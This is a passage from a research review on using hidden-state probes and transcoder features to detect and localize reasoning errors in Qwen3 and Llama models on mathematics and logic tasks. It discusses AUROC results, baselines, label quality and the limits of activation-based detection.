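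The team also used the probe to try to correct errors. On 65 corrupted problems, one Qwen model regenerated the previous step whenever the probe flagged a possible error. This corrected 21 answers but made 16 correct answers wrong. Sampling four continuations and keeping the one the probe rated least suspicious corrected 4 answers and made 1 wrong. Asking the model to recheck its work changed nothing.

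### Finding where a solution went wrong

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied natural failures in two Qwen3 models working on hard mathematics problems. A hidden-state probe predicted whether the final answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78, so most of what the probe could predict was also predictable from the text.

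The team then sorted the failed solutions by generating continuations from many points in each one. In some, a single step ended nearly all chance of reaching the right answer. In others, the model could have recovered at every point tested. The researchers rejected any solution that the probe gave less than a 50% chance of being right. For the larger model, this missed 81% of the first kind of failure and 47% of the second. A probe trained differently, but using the same activations, missed more of the second kind than the first, so which kind is harder to catch depends more on how the researchers trained the probe than on the model.

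Another probe was meant to find the damaging step. Damaging steps tend to come late, so the baseline was a rule that ignores the content and always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. For the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the target 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the probe, which did worse in all ten runs. Averaging five probes did slightly better than the rule in one of two versions.

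This result may understate what the activations contain because the targets were noisy. The researchers based them on as few as 4 continuations per point and tested only about every second step. The damaging step is also defined by utility rather than correctness, so it need not be the first false statement.

### Why simple probes did so poorly at Meta

Two of the studies used probes on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, for arithmetic. Goel and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.997, while Zhao and colleagues reached 0.54. Averaging the activations is unlikely to explain the difference, since both probes did so and the Meta team found that using the last token alone worked slightly worse.

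The source of the errors is a more likely explanation. Goel and colleagues planted wrong values in text the model read, whereas the errors in Meta's study were steps the model had just produced itself. A model that writes 7 × 14 too early is treating that as the right next step. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference between inserted and natural errors when small models had to detect them in written solutions.

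Having few errors to learn from probably also made the task harder. The logic dataset contained only about 250 wrong steps, and a probe on this model has 4,096 weights to learn. The choice of layer depended on a small validation set with even fewer errors. On two of the three tasks, the chosen layer was layer 0, before any computation, which suggests that the probes found nothing useful in the later layers. But the arithmetic data had nearly 1,900 wrong steps, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the difficulty there.

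CRV found a signal in the same steps, so the information was present in some form. The transcoder's features may be easier to learn from than raw activations. Subhnil and colleagues' classifier for types of failure also worked better on transcoder features, which gives some support for this, but the studies' designs differ too much to settle the question. Testing the Meta probe on errors planted in the same arithmetic problems would show how much the source of the error matters.

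### Limits on what activations can reveal

All these methods need a model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models generally do not provide. CRV needs the activations of the model that wrote the rationale, but the probes of Sun and colleagues need only those of a model that reads it. An open model could therefore, in principle, help check a closed model's rationales.

A probe also depends on the quality of its labels. For GSM8K, the Meta team used labels from a larger Llama model and reviewed them by hand. On a sample of logic and arithmetic steps, the larger model's labels agreed only modestly with human labels (a kappa of 0.26), while people agreed with one another at 0.42. Most disagreements were about steps after the first error. The team later removed those steps, so the final labels are probably better. The classifier will learn to repeat any systematic mistakes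 that remain.

Invented facts may be the hardest case. If a model has wrongly learned that Hubble was launched in 1992, it probably recalls that date much as it would a correct one, and its activations may show no sign of error. A date that the model is guessing could look different. The probe in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* was useful for deciding when to search for medical facts, so at least some factual errors seem to be detectable in the activations. All five studies in this section used mathematics or formal logic, so we can't tell from them how often factual errors are detectable. Labels from another model could make the problem worse if that model has learned the same wrong date.
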